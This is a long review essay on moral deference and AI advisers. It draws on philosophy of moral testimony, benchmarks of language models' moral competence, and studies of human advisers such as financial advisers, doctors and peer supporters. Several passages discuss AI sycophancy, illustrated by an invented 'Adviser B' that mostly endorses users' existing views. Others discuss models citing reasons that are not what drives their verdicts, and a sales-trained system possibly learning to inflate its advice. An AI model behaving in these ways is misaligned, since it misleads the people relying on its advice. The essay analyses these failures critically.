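Sreenivasan sees nothing wrong with deferring to moral experts. He uses "expert" to mean only someone who is more reliable than the person asking about that kind of question, and whom that person knows to be more reliable. Some people deny that there can be moral experts, because moral truth is open to everyone. Sreenivasan replies that even if everyone could learn equally well, they haven't all learned the same amount. Everyone agrees that children should defer to their parents, and it would be odd if the difference in moral knowledge vanished on the day the children came of age.

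McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, argues that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they justify belief. Some philosophers think a listener needs independent grounds for trusting a speaker, and others think a speaker's word is enough unless there is some reason to doubt it. McShane argues that on all the major theories of either kind, testimony about right and wrong justifies belief in the same way as testimony about trains. McShane's claim is compatible with Howell's view, because a justified belief may still fail to move the person who holds it. It also allows that, in practice, it may be much harder to find out who is reliable about promises than who is reliable about trains.

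Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, asked 451 Americans about Eleanor, a character Hills invented, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. In one version she asks a reliable friend, believes the friend's answer and becomes a vegetarian. In the other she hears the same answer but thinks it through first. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' feelings towards her averaged 2.86 when she deferred and 3.60 when she didn't. They were also much less inclined to say that she was being true to herself when she deferred. In a second study of 901 people, participants again felt somewhat less positive about her when she deferred on the moral question, but deferring on how to cook meat made no difference to how they felt about her.

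These reactions are fairly mild, since the Eleanor who deferred scored close to neutral in both studies, and they don't settle who is right. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers one explanation, which is that people are suspicious of deferring to someone no better placed to judge than they are. If so, they should object less when they know the adviser is better placed, and that is the only case Sreenivasan's argument needs.

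Fileva defends a moderate version of the objection. People don't mind if a woman lets her friend work out the tip because she can't be bothered, but they expect her to try to settle a moral question herself before deferring to her friend. Fileva writes that "moral deference is guilty until proven innocent," though good reasons can often justify it. Someone who is still stuck after thinking about a problem for weeks would seem to have such a reason, while someone who asks an assistant before thinking at all would not.

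### Advice that comes with reasons

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that deference can give people moral knowledge but not moral understanding. Howell explains that, for Hills, someone who understands why something is right can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also work out the conclusion from the reasons, find the reasons for a given conclusion, and do both in a similar case.

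Suppose the priest correctly tells the daughter that her promise no longer binds her, but gives no reason. She books the room. On the same afternoon six years ago, she also promised never to sell her father's piano, and she can't tell whether that promise has lapsed too. If she understood that the first promise lapsed because her father now needs more care at night than either of them had imagined, she would see that this reason doesn't apply to the piano.

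An assistant usually gives reasons for its advice, and users can ask for more, whereas the priest gives only a verdict. If the daughter sees for herself why the promise no longer binds her, she isn't deferring, and Hills's objection doesn't apply. As Fileva notes, the adviser could then change their mind without the listener needing to change theirs. The daughter could test herself by imagining that the assistant tells her tomorrow it was wrong. If she would then stop believing what she believes today, she was relying on the assistant's word and not on its reasons.

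She might fail that test even after reading three careful paragraphs. People can take a good explanation as a sign that the adviser is clever and believe the conclusion for that reason. In the experiment where ChatGPT's advice swayed people with or without reasons, the reasons may have had very little effect.

Listening only to advisers who can explain themselves would also be a mistake. Howell describes Ursula, who has never studied ethics and explains her reasons poorly, but who reliably does the right thing and recommends it to others. He contrasts her with Sam, who has written two excellent dissertations, one defending utilitarianism and one attacking it. Sam can justify either side's verdict on anything, so when the two theories disagree, he asks the app which is true. He understands the resulting verdict as well as anyone, yet Howell thinks he lacks something that Ursula has. A rule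 that advice must come with good explanations would favour Sam over Ursula, and it would also favour language models, which can usually give an explanation.

Sreenivasan also replies to Hills that if the man with the cousin can't grasp Gina's reasons, he can only defer, guess or do nothing. None of these will give him understanding, so the value of understanding is no reason to choose one over another. If he could have worked out the answer, perhaps he should have, but then his mistake was to give up thinking, and he would have made the same mistake by guessing. The daughter may not be able to work out the answer herself, as Hills would like, because she has two weeks, little sleep and a father who may get out of the house again.

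The daughter can also keep thinking after the fortnight is over. A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), points out that the value of understanding is no reason to exclude other people's testimony from an ongoing inquiry. She could book the room because her aunt thinks she should, and work out over the following months what she still owes her father. If she decides her aunt was wrong, she can sometimes put things right.

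### Two advisers

These defences of deference depend on the adviser being more reliable than the person asking. But "more reliable" usually means more reliable on average, and an adviser can be better on average yet worse in the cases where someone most needs advice.

In an invented example, every question has two possible answers, one of them right, and a user without help would get 70 out of 100 right. Adviser A is right 85% of the time, whatever the user thinks. Adviser B pays more attention to the user's opinion, endorsing it in 95% of the cases where the user is right but correcting it in only 40% of those where the user is wrong. The table shows how many questions the user would get right by always following each adviser.

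| | Where the user was right (70 cases) | Where the user was wrong (30 cases) | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Adviser A | 59.5 | 25.5 | 85 |
| Adviser B | 66.5 | 12 | 78.5 |

Both advisers help, but a user who follows B keeps 18 of the original 30 mistakes, or 60%, while a user who follows A keeps only 4.5. The gap between their overall scores, 85% for A and 78.5% for B, looks modest by comparison. B earns most of its score by agreeing with people who were already right.

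The totals also depend on who is asking. For someone who would have got 85 right alone, A leaves the score unchanged, while B raises it to 86.75. B now has the better average, though it still leaves 60% of the mistakes uncorrected. If someone asks only about problems hard enough that they would get half wrong, A still scores 85% and B falls to 67.5%. A company that tested both advisers on easy questions could truthfully report that B was better, then sell it to people with hard questions, who would do better with A.

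B has some merits. It talks the user out of only 3.5 correct answers, compared with 10.5 for A, and its rare disagreements deserve attention because it is right in 77% of them, against 71% for A. But B's agreement is much weaker evidence than A's. The user is right 79% of the time when B agrees, compared with 93% when A agrees, and 79% is only slightly above the 70% the user started with. If the daughter already wants to move her father and B supports her, she should be only slightly more confident.

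A friend who hates quarrels behaves rather like B, and so does a language model that habitually flatters its users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Adviser A's 85% doesn't show which questions it gets wrong. A might get every question about promises wrong and nearly everything else right, and then the daughter should ignore it. The percentage also counts a tactless birthday message and an abandoned parent as one mistake each, while anyone who accepts Enoch's argument will care how badly a mistake would wrong somebody. And if a million carers put the same question to the same assistant, they may all get the same wrong answer. If they each asked an aunt instead, the mistakes would vary, and carers who compared notes would have a chance of noticing them.

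### Judging reliability without an answer key

The example assumed that somebody knew the right answers, but for most questions about how to live, nobody has a list of them. Moral track records also raise an old puzzle, because anyone who can check that an adviser has been right must be able to recognise the right answer, and then they don't seem to need the adviser.

Howell thinks this puzzle is weaker than it looks. A person who judges well about some values can use those judgments to establish that an adviser is reliable, and then defer to the adviser on questions about other values. The daughter knows what counts as fair between her brother and herself, so she can see whether an adviser is sensible about that before she asks about the promise. People also rely on what others tell them about an adviser's record, as they do with scientists. If people had to establish a source's reliability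 before they could learn from it, they would first have to establish the reliability of whatever told them the source was reliable, and so on, and they would never learn anything.

Sreenivasan adds that it is easier to be reliable about one virtue than about what to do all things considered. Gina may be an excellent judge of generosity but a poor judge of loyalty, and she may have no special skill at deciding between them when they conflict. Her advice can still improve the man's decision, though he has to complete it himself. This favours recording an adviser's reliability separately for each kind of question over giving a single score for moral wisdom.

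Most tests of language models' ethical competence have checked whether the models give the right answers. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated this competence. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's judgements with a reference standard, such as the views of paid online workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on most moral questions of any complexity, and that there is no neutral way to turn their views into an answer key.

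Majority votes can contradict each other even when each voter is consistent. Suppose three carers agree that the father should stay at home if, and only if, the promise still binds and a binding promise outweighs his safety. The first accepts both conditions, so she thinks he should stay. The second thinks the promise binds but doesn't outweigh his safety. The third thinks a binding promise would outweigh his safety, but that this one no longer binds. The second and third therefore think he should go into the home. Majorities of two to one then hold that the promise binds, that a binding promise outweighs his safety, and that he should go into the home. Given the rule all three carers accept, an adviser that learned these majority views would contradict itself.

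Snoswell and colleagues propose that a model should be reasonable in the way people in a society with many moral outlooks expect one another to be. On their account, a reasonable adviser gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can support them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. They want developers to test whether users can steer a model towards their own moral outlook within those limits. Only 13 of the 69 papers tested this.

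A tester who demands consistency can expose adviser B without an answer key. The tester could put each question to an adviser twice, once for a user who leans towards yes and once for a user who leans towards no, while keeping the facts the same. One user must be right and the other wrong, but the tester needn't know which. A ignores their opinions, so it gives both the same answer. B agrees with the user who is right 95% of the time and with the one who is wrong 60% of the time, so it must agree with both, and contradict itself, at least 55% of the time. The tester would have to design the pairs carefully, because in life advice a person's wishes are often among the facts. If the daughter dreads another winter of broken nights, a good adviser should take that into account, but not her opinion about whether promises lapse.

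Consistency alone isn't enough, since an adviser who told every carer to keep every promise, however dangerous, would be perfectly consistent. Snoswell and colleagues therefore also want verdicts to fall within an acceptable range. Clear cases, such as the confused man locked in alone, can help mark the limits of that range.

Their other main complaint is that nearly all the tests give the model a short case in which someone has already picked out the morally important facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then marking it on the remaining 1%. The daughter won't present her problem so neatly. She may write two pages about fees and mention the promise in passing, or leave out that her father was still well when he asked for it. A good adviser would notice the promise and ask about it. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model can tell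 when it needs more information. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, partly addressed this complaint by testing whether models could identify the morally relevant features of a case and weigh them.

None of the 69 papers checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that led to its verdict. If the daughter can assess the reasons herself, this gap matters less to her than to anyone trying to predict how the model will treat the next user. An assistant that cites the father's safety, but is really responding to the daughter's wish to move him, may cite his happiness at home to another daughter who wants her father to stay there.

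In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, express this concern as a distinction between moral performance and moral competence. Moral performance is producing appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Much of B's performance comes from agreeing with users who happen to be right, and to that extent B lacks competence. The paper recommends both adversarial tests, designed to make a model fail, and confirmatory tests, designed to find evidence that it responds to the right considerations. It also recommends tests that suit a model whose users around the world hold different moral views.

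According to UAB, one co-author's university, the team thinks evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable moral performance at scale. Anyone who believes reliability is enough should therefore care how an adviser reaches its answers, because no test can include every situation users will bring. But competence in this sense doesn't include remorse or a capacity to suffer. The tests would check whether the father's fear influenced the advice, not whether the adviser felt anything about it.

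*Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard working paper by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu on what they call ethical-moral intelligence, shows how hard such results can be to interpret. They want evaluators to assess a model's moral expertise, its sensitivity to moral issues, the coherence between what it expresses and what it chooses, and its transparency about its values. In April 2025 they gave four models, which developers have since replaced, dilemmas from an older study of people. "Taboo" trade-offs were between a sacred value, such as workers' safety, and a secular one, such as profit. "Routine" trade-offs were between two secular values, and "tragic" ones were between two sacred values, as when a chief executive can afford to improve either safety at work or the environment. Each model went through the protocol 15 times, for a total of 60 trials.

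The models rated the tragic trade-offs about as difficult as the routine ones, and much more difficult than the taboo ones. In the routine trade-offs, they chose the non-committal midpoint about half the time. But in 52 of the 60 tragic trade-offs, they chose the same side, the one that addressed a direct threat to people's safety. People divide roughly evenly on these. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models appear to agonise over the choice while following a narrow moral code that they don't disclose.

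That reading may be too harsh. A doctor can find a decision agonising and still make it the same way each time. Fifteen runs of one model are also more like one person answering fifteen times than like fifteen people, so we should expect them to vary less. The models may also partly have preferred whichever option came first. The favoured side was always listed first, and even in the routine trade-offs the models chose the first option 26 times and the second three times.

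Hubbard and colleagues propose giving models separate badges for separate competencies instead of a single score, which suits life advice well. A badge for correcting users who are wrong would distinguish A from B. They also suggest that a model should point out moral ambiguity and then decline to recommend anything. This would protect the daughter from false certainty, but it would also leave her without a recommendation when she has thought hard, is still stuck and has four days left.

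Badges would be hard to award for now. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, benchmarks define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

### Values that don't fit together

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz thinks the difficulty comes from the nature of values, not just the design of the tests. Truths about the physical world form a system. They don't contradict one another, and many follow from others, so someone who knows enough of them can fill gaps and catch mistakes. A model that has learned where a river rises and which towns it passes can rule out a false report about where it meets the sea. Queloz argues that truths about values are much less systematic. Loyalty and honesty can require incompatible actions without either being a mistake, and even a full account of one may not help much in understanding the other.

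If he is right, models can't extend their moral knowledge from familiar cases to new ones as safely as they extend their knowledge of rivers. Anyone who extrapolates from an adviser's track record faces the same problem. Howell recommended testing an adviser on values one understands and then trusting it on others. That works best if being right about the first makes an adviser more likely to be right about the second. An assistant that is excellent on fairness between siblings may have learned little that bears on a promise to a man who can no longer release anyone from it. The daughter would do better to test it on other promises, including some she is sure people should keep and some she is sure they may break.

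One response is to build an adviser around a single person's values, so that it needn't settle how everyone's values fit together. *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (Leuenberger, 2025) argues against this, drawing on Queloz's own view that working out what to do is a personal matter. An adviser that had already combined the daughter's values would have done the part she most needs to do herself. Leuenberger prefers a generalist adviser, which isn't fitted to any one user.

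Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, agrees about personalised advisers but thinks generalist ones also have limits. A generalist can set out what honesty, loyalty and safety each require, but if no system ranks them, it cannot derive the right balance for this daughter and this father. In a separate exchange, he warned that neither personalising advisers nor having them reason with users is enough to stop bad actors from manipulating people through them. The recipient of that criticism replied in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*.

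Queloz's argument applies to human advisers too, because the aunt has no system from which to derive the balance either. An adviser can still be reliable about a good deal else, since many bad decisions come from overlooking something, such as a night carer or a brother who could take two evenings a week, rather than from misjudging how much each consideration matters. An assistant that regularly spotted what people had overlooked could improve their decisions even if it had no view on how to rank loyalty against safety. Researchers could measure this fairly directly by asking people some months later whether the assistant had raised anything important they had missed, and whether they wished it had raised something else.

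## Evidence from human advisers: stakes, distance and shared experience

Philosophers who want an adviser to be capable of remorse, suffering or answering for mistakes want someone who is involved, but an older tradition prefers an adviser who stands back. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that people can judge their own conduct properly only by looking at it as an impartial spectator would. Someone in the middle of a quarrel exaggerates his own injuries and hardly notices the other person's. Smith called this self-deceit "the source of half the disorders of human life".

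Smith's spectator is impartial but still has feelings. He judges by sympathy, which for Smith meant imagining oneself in another person's situation and feeling some of what one would feel there. This feeling is weaker than the other person's, which Smith thought was useful because an angry man who wants a bystander's sympathy has to lower his anger to a level the bystander can share. The spectator doesn't need to have had the same trouble, for which Smith, like Véliz, used the example of childbirth.

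Smith also described a person who has lost his reason and laughs and sings, unaware of his misery. Onlookers pity him because they imagine being in his state while somehow still able to understand it. Such a spectator would consider what the daughter's father has lost, even on mornings when he is cheerful. But the spectator might mistake his own horror of dementia for the father's suffering.

Two centuries later, the American philosopher Roderick Firth described a less emotional figure in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He proposed, roughly, that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's situation, is consistent and has no personal interest in the matter. He is also dispassionate, which for Firth meant that he can't feel emotions directed at particular people as such,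 like jealousy or personal hatred. Otherwise, he is a normal human being.

An AI assistant has no brother to be jealous of, but it doesn't know every fact, and Véliz would deny that it can vividly imagine anything. Firth was also defining moral words rather than describing a good adviser. Richard Brandt objected that two people could meet all of Firth's conditions and still disagree because they were raised differently. Even perfect detachment, then, might not settle whether the daughter's promise binds her.

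Smith and Firth relied mostly on reflection and everyday observation. Economists and psychologists have since measured how involvement affects advice, though rarely on questions as hard as the daughter's.

### Advisers with money at stake

Having a stake in the outcome doesn't necessarily make someone a good adviser. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) studied a large sample of Canadian financial advisers and their clients, and found that the advisers typically invested their own money just as they advised. They traded often, chased funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive, actively managed funds and didn't diversify enough. Their net returns were −3% a year, about the same as their clients'.

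The advisers went on investing this way after they had left the industry, so they seem to have believed their own advice and not just held these portfolios to persuade clients to do the same. It cost them money. A stake gives an adviser a reason to be right, but she can still fail to see her mistakes, especially when luck affects the results so much. The study doesn't show that stakes are useless, however, because it had no comparison group of similar advisers who kept their savings elsewhere.

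Conflicts of interest also played some part. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the research, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. But most of the variation in what advisers earned came from differences in their beliefs about investing.

Estate agents are a clearer case of advisers who behave differently when the whole outcome is theirs. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared houses that agents sold for clients with houses they sold for themselves. According to the NBER's summary, *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, the data covered 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 houses owned by agents. After controlling for location, condition and other characteristics, they found that the agents' own houses sold for about 3.7% more and stayed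 on the market about nine and a half days longer. The gap was larger where agents had a larger information advantage over their clients.

The agent's pay helps explain this. A selling agent typically kept only 1.5% of the price. On a $300,000 house, holding out for another 3.7% would earn the owner about $11,000 before fees, but the agent would get less than $170 of it for an extra week or more of work. An agent could therefore do better by persuading the client to accept an early offer and moving on to the next house. Han and Hong (2014) cite another study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas with the same finding. Agents may also be more patient sellers than their clients, or look after their houses in ways the records miss, so incentives might not explain the whole gap.

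The client's agent had only a small stake, and it rewarded haste. An adviser on a fixed salary would have no reason to hurry the sale, but also no financial reason to wait for a better offer. Similarly, if the daughter consulted a placement agent whom care homes paid for each new resident, that agent would gain from the move. She might do better with an adviser who gained nothing from it, as long as that adviser had some other reason to take care over the decision.

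Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser's suggestions more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Volunteers saw a jar briefly and guessed its value with help from advisers who had seen it better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, and those paid for high guesses suggested about $20. When the second group knew that the guesser would learn how they were paid, they suggested about $24. Guessers allowed for some of the bias, but not enough, and they guessed higher on average with the disclosure than without it.

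The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerate partly because they expect people to discount their advice, and partly because they feel entitled to exaggerate once they have warned them. They examined both explanations in a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Other experiments have produced results more favorable to disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

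Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratories because the experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. They note that bias in medicine is often unintentional. A doctor who honestly believes in an expensive operation may be just as convincing after disclosing his fee. Likewise, the Canadian advisers could have truthfully shown clients their own portfolios, which would have reassured the clients without helping them.

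### Thinking about somebody else's problem

King Solomon was famous for advising others wisely, but he managed his own affairs badly. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, Grossmann and Kross (2014) asked whether this is a common human failing. They had 104 students in romantic relationships imagine that a partner had confessed to sleeping with a close friend. Of these students, 51 imagined their own partner confessing, and 53 imagined their best friend's partner confessing. The students then answered questions about four aspects of wise reasoning: recognising the limits of one's knowledge, looking for compromise, considering other people's perspectives, and seeing several ways events might unfold. Those who thought about a friend scored about one standard deviation higher, which is a very large difference for a psychology experiment.

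In a second experiment, with 120 students, Grossmann and Kross told some people to think about the affair in the first person ("Why am I feeling this way?") and others to use names and the third person. People who thought about their own trouble in the third person did about as well as people who thought about a friend's. So the daughter could gain some distance without an adviser by asking what she would tell a friend whose father had twice left the house in his slippers.

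In the third experiment, 469 adults, some aged 20 to 40 and others aged 60 to 80, imagined a betrayal by a friend or relative. People again reasoned more wisely about someone else's trouble than about their own, though the gap was smaller. The older group reasoned no more wisely than the younger one about either their own problems or other people's. This counts against the idea that a long life makes a good adviser, though earlier research had found that older people reason better about strangers' conflicts.

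These scores measure how people said they reasoned, not whether they would have given good advice. Looking for compromise counted as wise, but someone whose partner has had an affair may do better to leave. Compromise is also easy to recommend to someone else. In the third experiment, Grossmann and Kross dropped a question about how certain people were of their answers because it didn't fit with the other questions, even though admitting uncertainty sounds like part of wisdom.

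Later research suggests that the effect is real but modest. Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, combined 20 samples from six articles and found an average difference of 0.317 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.209 to 0.424. If scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 59% chance that a random person thinking about someone else's conflict will score higher than a random person thinking about their own, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The average difference was 0.475 in samples of fewer than 100 people and 0.222 in larger ones. This pattern can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, but Lin and colleagues had too few studies to test for that. The effect was also about half as large among working adults as among college students.

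The distance may also depend on how people think about their friends. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, asked 230 Chinese and 239 American participants to recall an ongoing conflict, either their own or a close friend's. On a five-point scale, Americans averaged 3.58 for their own conflicts and 3.74 for a friend's. The two Chinese averages were nearly equal, at 3.92 and 3.97. The gap didn't differ significantly between the two countries, so the difference may be due to chance, but a second study with 189 people from each country produced a similar pattern.

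In a third study, 321 Chinese participants recalled either a time they felt awe, such as when seeing a magnificent landscape, or an ordinary day. Only those who had recalled awe reasoned more wisely about a friend's conflict than their own. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people in China may experience a close friend's troubles as partly their own, and so reflect on them with less distance. If that is right, an adviser who takes the daughter's trouble to heart may lose some of an outsider's advantage.

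### What doctors recommend and what they would choose

Distance can also change advice without clearly improving it. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves* (2011), Peter Ubel and colleagues asked doctors to imagine either having colon cancer or advising a patient who had it. According to MJA InSight+ (2011), both treatments on offer cured 80% of patients without complications. One cured a further 4% but left them with complications, while the remaining 16% died within two years. The other treatment avoided these complications, but more patients died.

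Ubel and colleagues randomly assigned doctors either to choose a treatment for themselves or to advise a patient. Among the 242 doctors who answered, 37.8% of those choosing for themselves picked the treatment with more deaths, while 24.5% of those advising a patient recommended it. In a bird flu scenario with 698 doctors, the figures were 62.9% and 48.5%. Because the assignment was random, the difference in roles probably caused the difference in choices.

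An MJA InSight+ article suggests that doctors deciding about their own treatment should ask what they would recommend to a patient. That assumes the recommendation is the better choice, but as the article says, preferring death to disability isn't necessarily irrational. A patient with that preference might get better advice from a doctor who said what she would do herself.

But the doctors may have been wrong about how bad the complications would be. Walsh and Ayton (2009) discuss evidence that people misjudge life with poor health because they don't foresee how far they would adapt to it. In one line of research, exercises that drew people's attention to adaptation reduced the error. So doctors might have given better advice when they were detached than when they imagined being the frightened patient, but Ubel's study could not test this.

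Research on dementia suggests another explanation for the gap. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia*, a 2024 paper on advanced dementia, discusses an Israeli survey in which many doctors thought a feeding tube would prevent pneumonia and pressure sores in such patients, yet more than two-thirds said they wouldn't want one themselves. The paper suggests that doctors feel pressure from social norms, their workplace and the patient's family when they treat patients, but not when they decide for themselves. If so, the doctor who advises a patient is less detached than she looks. Having to answer to other people can push an adviser towards whatever is easiest to defend, which may not be what she thinks best.

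The gap between what people would choose for themselves and what they would recommend doesn't always go in the same direction. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7% of doctors said they would accept an intensive cancer therapy with a 1% chance of helping, but only 3% would recommend it to a patient. Among healthy people without medical training, 10% would accept it and 21% would recommend it. The daughter might therefore ask her father's doctor what he recommends, what he would choose for his own father, and, if the answers differ, why.

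### Having been through it

An adviser who has been through the same thing may know something that a detached one can't work out. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) describes the speed-dating experiment that Scientific American cited, in which women predicted how much they would enjoy meeting a man more accurately from another woman's report than from his profile. The experiment involved 33 women and eight men, who met for five minutes, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. The report was only a number from 1 to 100 for how much the other woman had enjoyed meeting the man, but it roughly halved the error in the women's predictions.

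Only 25 women made the predictions. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, gave a similar result. According to a National Science Foundation grant report, the researchers also found that people in a Korean sample made too little use of other people's reports of their experiences. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, found that a stranger's experience can be just as good a guide as a friend's. People tend to think the friend's will be better.

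These results support the value of experience in an adviser, but not of closeness or concern. The first woman had nothing to gain from the second woman's evening, probably never met her, and conveyed everything useful in a single number. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) adds that the method works poorly when people's reactions vary widely, and that the experience needs to be recent. Families react differently to a move into care, so the daughter should ask several people whose parents moved in the past few months. Their answers would help her predict how she and her father might feel, but wouldn't tell her whether she may break her promise.

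Experience can also make people less sympathetic. In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (2015), Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren report that people who had got through a hardship, such as bullying or unemployment, judged someone who was failing to cope with it more harshly than people who had never faced it did, but were more sympathetic to someone who was coping. In one of the studies, 99 of 112 participants expected a teacher who had been bullied to show more compassion to a struggling victim of bullying than a teacher who had not.

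People who have been through a hardship may be less sympathetic to someone struggling with it. One explanation is that they forget how hard it felt but remember that they managed. A friend who nursed her own mother for five years without raising her voice may be the wrong person for a daughter to confide in about shouting at hers.

### Counsellors and peer supporters

Addiction treatment provides evidence about more serious advice, because many counsellors have recovered from addictions themselves. In *Substance Abuse Counselors With and Without a Personal History of Chemical Dependency* (2000), John Culbreth reviewed research comparing them with counsellors who had never been addicted. The two groups often differed in their attitudes and methods, but their clients did about equally well. The studies were mostly small, and few assigned clients at random. Counsellors in recovery have also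 often had less formal training, and their experience may have made up for this.

Even so, patients can do much better with one counsellor than with another. McLellan and colleagues (1988) followed 61 men taking methadone for opioid addiction, whose clinic reassigned them to four other counsellors when two resigned. Drug use and unemployment fell among the patients of one new counsellor and rose among those of another. If such differences are common, and counsellors' own histories of addiction don't explain them, patients should ask how well a counsellor's other patients have done before they ask about the counsellor's personal experience of addiction.

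Alcoholics Anonymous relies on shared experience more than almost any other organisation, since its members have all wanted to stop drinking. Kelly, Humphreys and Ferri (2020) reviewed 27 studies with 10,565 participants for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They found that structured programmes designed to get people involved in Alcoholics Anonymous led to more continuous abstinence than established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. But clinicians ran these programmes, and members of Alcoholics Anonymous also get regular meetings, new friends and somebody to ring at night. The studies don't show how much of the benefit came from hearing advice from someone who had been an alcoholic.

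Mental health services allow a closer comparison, because some employ former patients in the same jobs as professionals. Another Cochrane review, by Pitt and colleagues (2013), covered 11 randomised trials with 2,796 people. In the five trials that compared former patients with professionals in similar roles, clients of both groups reported similar quality of life, symptoms and satisfaction.

White and colleagues (2020) reviewed 19 trials of one-to-one peer support, usually added to ordinary care. The support modestly improved people's own sense of recovery and of control over their lives, but it had no clear effect on symptoms or hospital admissions. Cooper and colleagues (2024) examined 35 reviews of peer support and also found mixed results.

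So shared experience may do more for hope and confidence than for the illness. That would still help the daughter, whose father won't recover whatever anyone advises. It also fits the earlier thought that she would feel less alone if someone could truthfully say "I shouted too". But peer supporters usually have training, and adding one to a service gives each client more time with another person, so a visitor who was patient but had never been ill might have some of the same effect.

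### People who are good at the thing itself

People also look for advisers who have succeeded at what they want to do. The daughter might admire a cousin who cared for both parents at home and stayed cheerful, and assume the cousin would know how to do it. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, tested this kind of assumption in studies with 8,693 participants, mostly using a game in which players had 60 seconds to make words from a board of letters. Of more than 1,100 people asked whose advice they would want, most preferred the best players.

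The researchers then had 100 people play six rounds and write advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played one round, then received either advice from a randomly chosen adviser or no advice. Advice helped, but the best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's. An experiment with darts produced a similar pattern. Recipients believed the best players' advice had helped them more, even though they knew nothing about who had written it.

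The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* reports that the researchers looked for an explanation by having two assistants, who didn't know the hypothesis, rate the advice for seven properties, including how authoritative, clear and practical it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people thought the advice was, but that number had no relation to how much they improved. Top performers wrote more, and they may also have left out basic points they no longer had to think about, or offered more suggestions than anybody could use in a minute.

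Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, points out that the study looked only at short-term improvement, and that an adviser's own performance may matter more in other activities. A word game is weak evidence that a good marriage teaches people nothing about marriage. But the cousin may have coped because her parents slept through the night, and she may never have noticed that this was the reason. The finding about length is more worrying, because an assistant can produce twenty suggestions about the care home in a few seconds, and the daughter might be impressed by all of them but have the energy to act on only two.

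### What the absence of stakes would mean in a machine

Some of these results apply to any adviser, human or not, because they are counterexamples to general claims. The Canadian advisers show that having one's own money at risk doesn't guarantee good advice. The speed daters show that a person can give useful guidance without caring what happens to the recipient or being accountable for it.

But these studies can't show whether useful advice requires an adviser who can have stakes, because every adviser in them was human. The woman who rated her date had no interest in the next woman's date, but she could be bored, charmed or embarrassed on her own date. Comparing a brother who stands to inherit with a neighbour who doesn't can show how a financial interest affects advice, but it reveals very little about an adviser that can't want anything.

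The likely causes of each result suggest which ones might carry over to an assistant. Distance seems to help people because it reduces their concern for themselves. An assistant may have no such concern, but it could still adopt too much of the daughter's view, since she writes every message in the first person and her brother never gets to reply. If advisers in the coin-jar experiments exaggerated because they felt entitled to after a warning, they presumably had consciences to satisfy. The other explanation, that they inflated their advice because they expected it to be discounted, requires no conscience, so a system that a company had trained to increase sales might learn to do the same.

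The speed-dating result suggests that people can benefit from advice without seeing or hearing the adviser, because a single number was enough. But the number had to come from someone who had been on the date, so an assistant would still need to get it from a real person.

People without a stake in the outcome usually have other reasons to take care. A social worker wants to keep her job, a nurse who gives advice on a bus would hate to have misled someone, and even a stranger filling in a rating form has habits of honesty from the rest of her life. None of the studies in this section removed all of these reasons at once. An AI assistant may have none of them, and any care it takes must come from its training and the people who run it. Studies of people can't show how well that works as a substitute, because that requires examining the advice assistants actually give.

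## Experiments on advice from AI

Researchers who test advice from AI may ask whether people like it, follow it or benefit from it, and the answers can differ. The daughter might admire a graceful reply but ignore it, or resent a blunt one but act on it and be glad a year later. Liking is the easiest to measure because it takes only a rating scale, and many experiments have measured nothing else. Companies replace their models faster than journals publish papers, so most of these results concern outdated models.

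### A columnist and a chatbot

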